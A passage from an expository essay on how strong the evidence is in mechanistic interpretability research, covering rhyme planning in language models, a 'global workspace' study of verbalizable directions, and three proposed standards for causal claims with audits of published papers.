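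Some agreement between a graph and an edit is also uninformative, because the editing method guarantees it. When Lindsey and colleagues edit a feature that spans several layers, they hold the activations before a chosen layer at fixed values, so features in those earlier layers have to change as the graph predicts. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

The evidence supports the claim that this model chooses some rhymes in advance, but it doesn't show how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model improvised the rhymes in the other poems or their dictionary lacked features for the planned words. They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

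Extending the claim to other models would be riskier still. Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on this information. *What's the Plan?* reports that steering could change the rhyme across the models it covers. These findings may be compatible, because a direction can steer a model that doesn't normally depend on it, but the two studies also used different methods. Either way, a researcher relying on probes alone would have attributed planning to far more models than the patching results support.

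### Thoughts a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) compares part of a language model's activations with the *global workspace*, an idea from neuroscience. According to that theory, specialised processes in the brain work mostly in isolation, and we can report and reason with a piece of information once it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read.

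To look for something similar in a model, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the activations at layer l affects the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. If h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, they calculated the average

J(l) = E[∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(l, t)], with t′ ≥ t,

over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J(l) by the matrix that turns the last layer into scores for words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A direction is active when the model is disposed to say that word, now or later. For example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, the directions for "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

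The method selects directions by their average effect on the model's output, so their connection with output is expected. The surprising claim is that the model also uses them to reason. When these directions were suppressed by ablation, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it did worse at more complex internal reasoning. This shows that the directions are causally relevant to such reasoning. It is weaker evidence about their role, because almost any damage may impair difficult tasks more than easy ones. An equally large ablation elsewhere in the same layers is the relevant comparison.

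A training experiment provides better evidence. According to the workspace hypothesis, silent reasoning runs through representations of things the model might say, so changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without an interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Directions for words such as "honest" had become active in those situations, and ablating them undid most of the improvement. The hypothesis predicted a result that few people would otherwise have expected, and the ablation tested the proposed mechanism.

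The name "global workspace" rests on an inference to the best explanation. Gurnee and colleagues list five properties of these representations: the model can report them, summon them on instruction, reason with them and apply them to many tasks, and they make up only a small part of its activity. Separate experiments support each property. A shared workspace would explain why the same representations have all five, but other arrangements might too. They say that the model lacks several features of the brain's workspace, such as recurrent loops, and that they don't know whether information enters the model's workspace with the sudden "ignition" that neuroscientists describe. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

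The contents of the workspace also depend partly on how many directions researchers allow at a time. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many different sums of these directions can produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time, and admit that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. A claim that a particular word was "in the workspace" on a given prompt therefore needs more support than the claim that suppressing the directions together harms reasoning.

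Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects commentaries that the company invited as independent perspectives. One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience. They say that the paper they were discussing was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. That probably improved the paper, but it means their commentary is not a test by outsiders.

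### Three proposed standards

Three recent proposals try to make it clearer what such studies have shown. Hu and colleagues offer a sequence of questions, which researchers may take in any order and return to:

1. Is the neuron, feature or circuit under study the right kind of object to explain this behaviour?
2. Does the network use the information, or only contain it?
3. What operation does the component perform?
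4. How do the components depend on one another?
5. What stays the same across tasks, training runs and models?

They add that the answer to every question depends on how researchers measure. The first question is easy to forget. In one part of the brain, for example, researchers could still decode a task from the activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to it. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. The fifth question again involves explanatory reasoning, since an account that holds while the individual components change unifies more results than a list of components does. Researchers can use the principles to decide what to ask next, but not to determine how much evidence is enough.

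Lamsiyah and colleagues come closer to doing that, for SAE features. They grade the evidence separately for each type of claim:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts an outcome | Correlation on the training data | Success on new data against a relevant baseline | Tests for confounding, leaked data and generalisation |
| The feature has a role in a mechanism | Features active together, or edits without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways |
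| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness and persistence |

By this table, the rhyme experiment is at least moderate evidence for a role in a mechanism, because the edit at the line break had the predicted effect. The steering results across other models are evidence about control and belong in a different row. Each grade applies to a claim in a particular setting, so a paper can have strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

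The third proposal concerns what researchers should write down. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, observe that economists who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions under which their data would reveal it. They want interpretability papers to do the same:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
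2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show what would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

For the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the margin between the two names measures the right thing. Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers often report a good score instead of listing these assumptions. A large patching effect, for instance, can't show that the effect travelled through the normal pathway.

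To show that the problem is common, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three did so partly, and the two that kept them apart were written mainly to criticise existing methods. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of at random, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in the field.

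In a larger audit, two coders assessed 30 papers. Again, none received credit for a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 for the substitution of scores. When another coder later assessed the same 30 papers, kappa between the new and earlier disclosure labels was 0.08.

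The result of zero out of 30 is also less informative than it looks, because the coders in the larger audit saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract would seldom reveal whether the main text has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu are right that abstracts are what most readers see, but that doesn't make them evidence about the rest of the paper. The full-text audit of ten papers is better evidence on this point, despite its small size.

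A paper can also be open about its assumptions without having a dedicated section for them. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their graphs describe a substitute model, that some of their tests are guaranteed to succeed and that they selected their examples, so readers can work out which claims are at risk. Conversely, Lin and Liu accept that researchers might fill a compulsory section with standard phrases, and they want reviewers to look for real tests. They also exempt papers that make no causal claims, in response to critics who regard interpretability as engineering.

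The fourth of the five requirements is probably the most useful, because it makes researchers say what result would change their minds. Someone who assumes that a patch follows the normal pathway would have to predict, for example, that the effect should survive when she removes the part of the direction that later layers can't read. When Makelov and colleagues did this in the MLP layer of GPT-2, most of the effect disappeared, so a researcher who had written that prediction down beforehand would have known to withdraw the claim.
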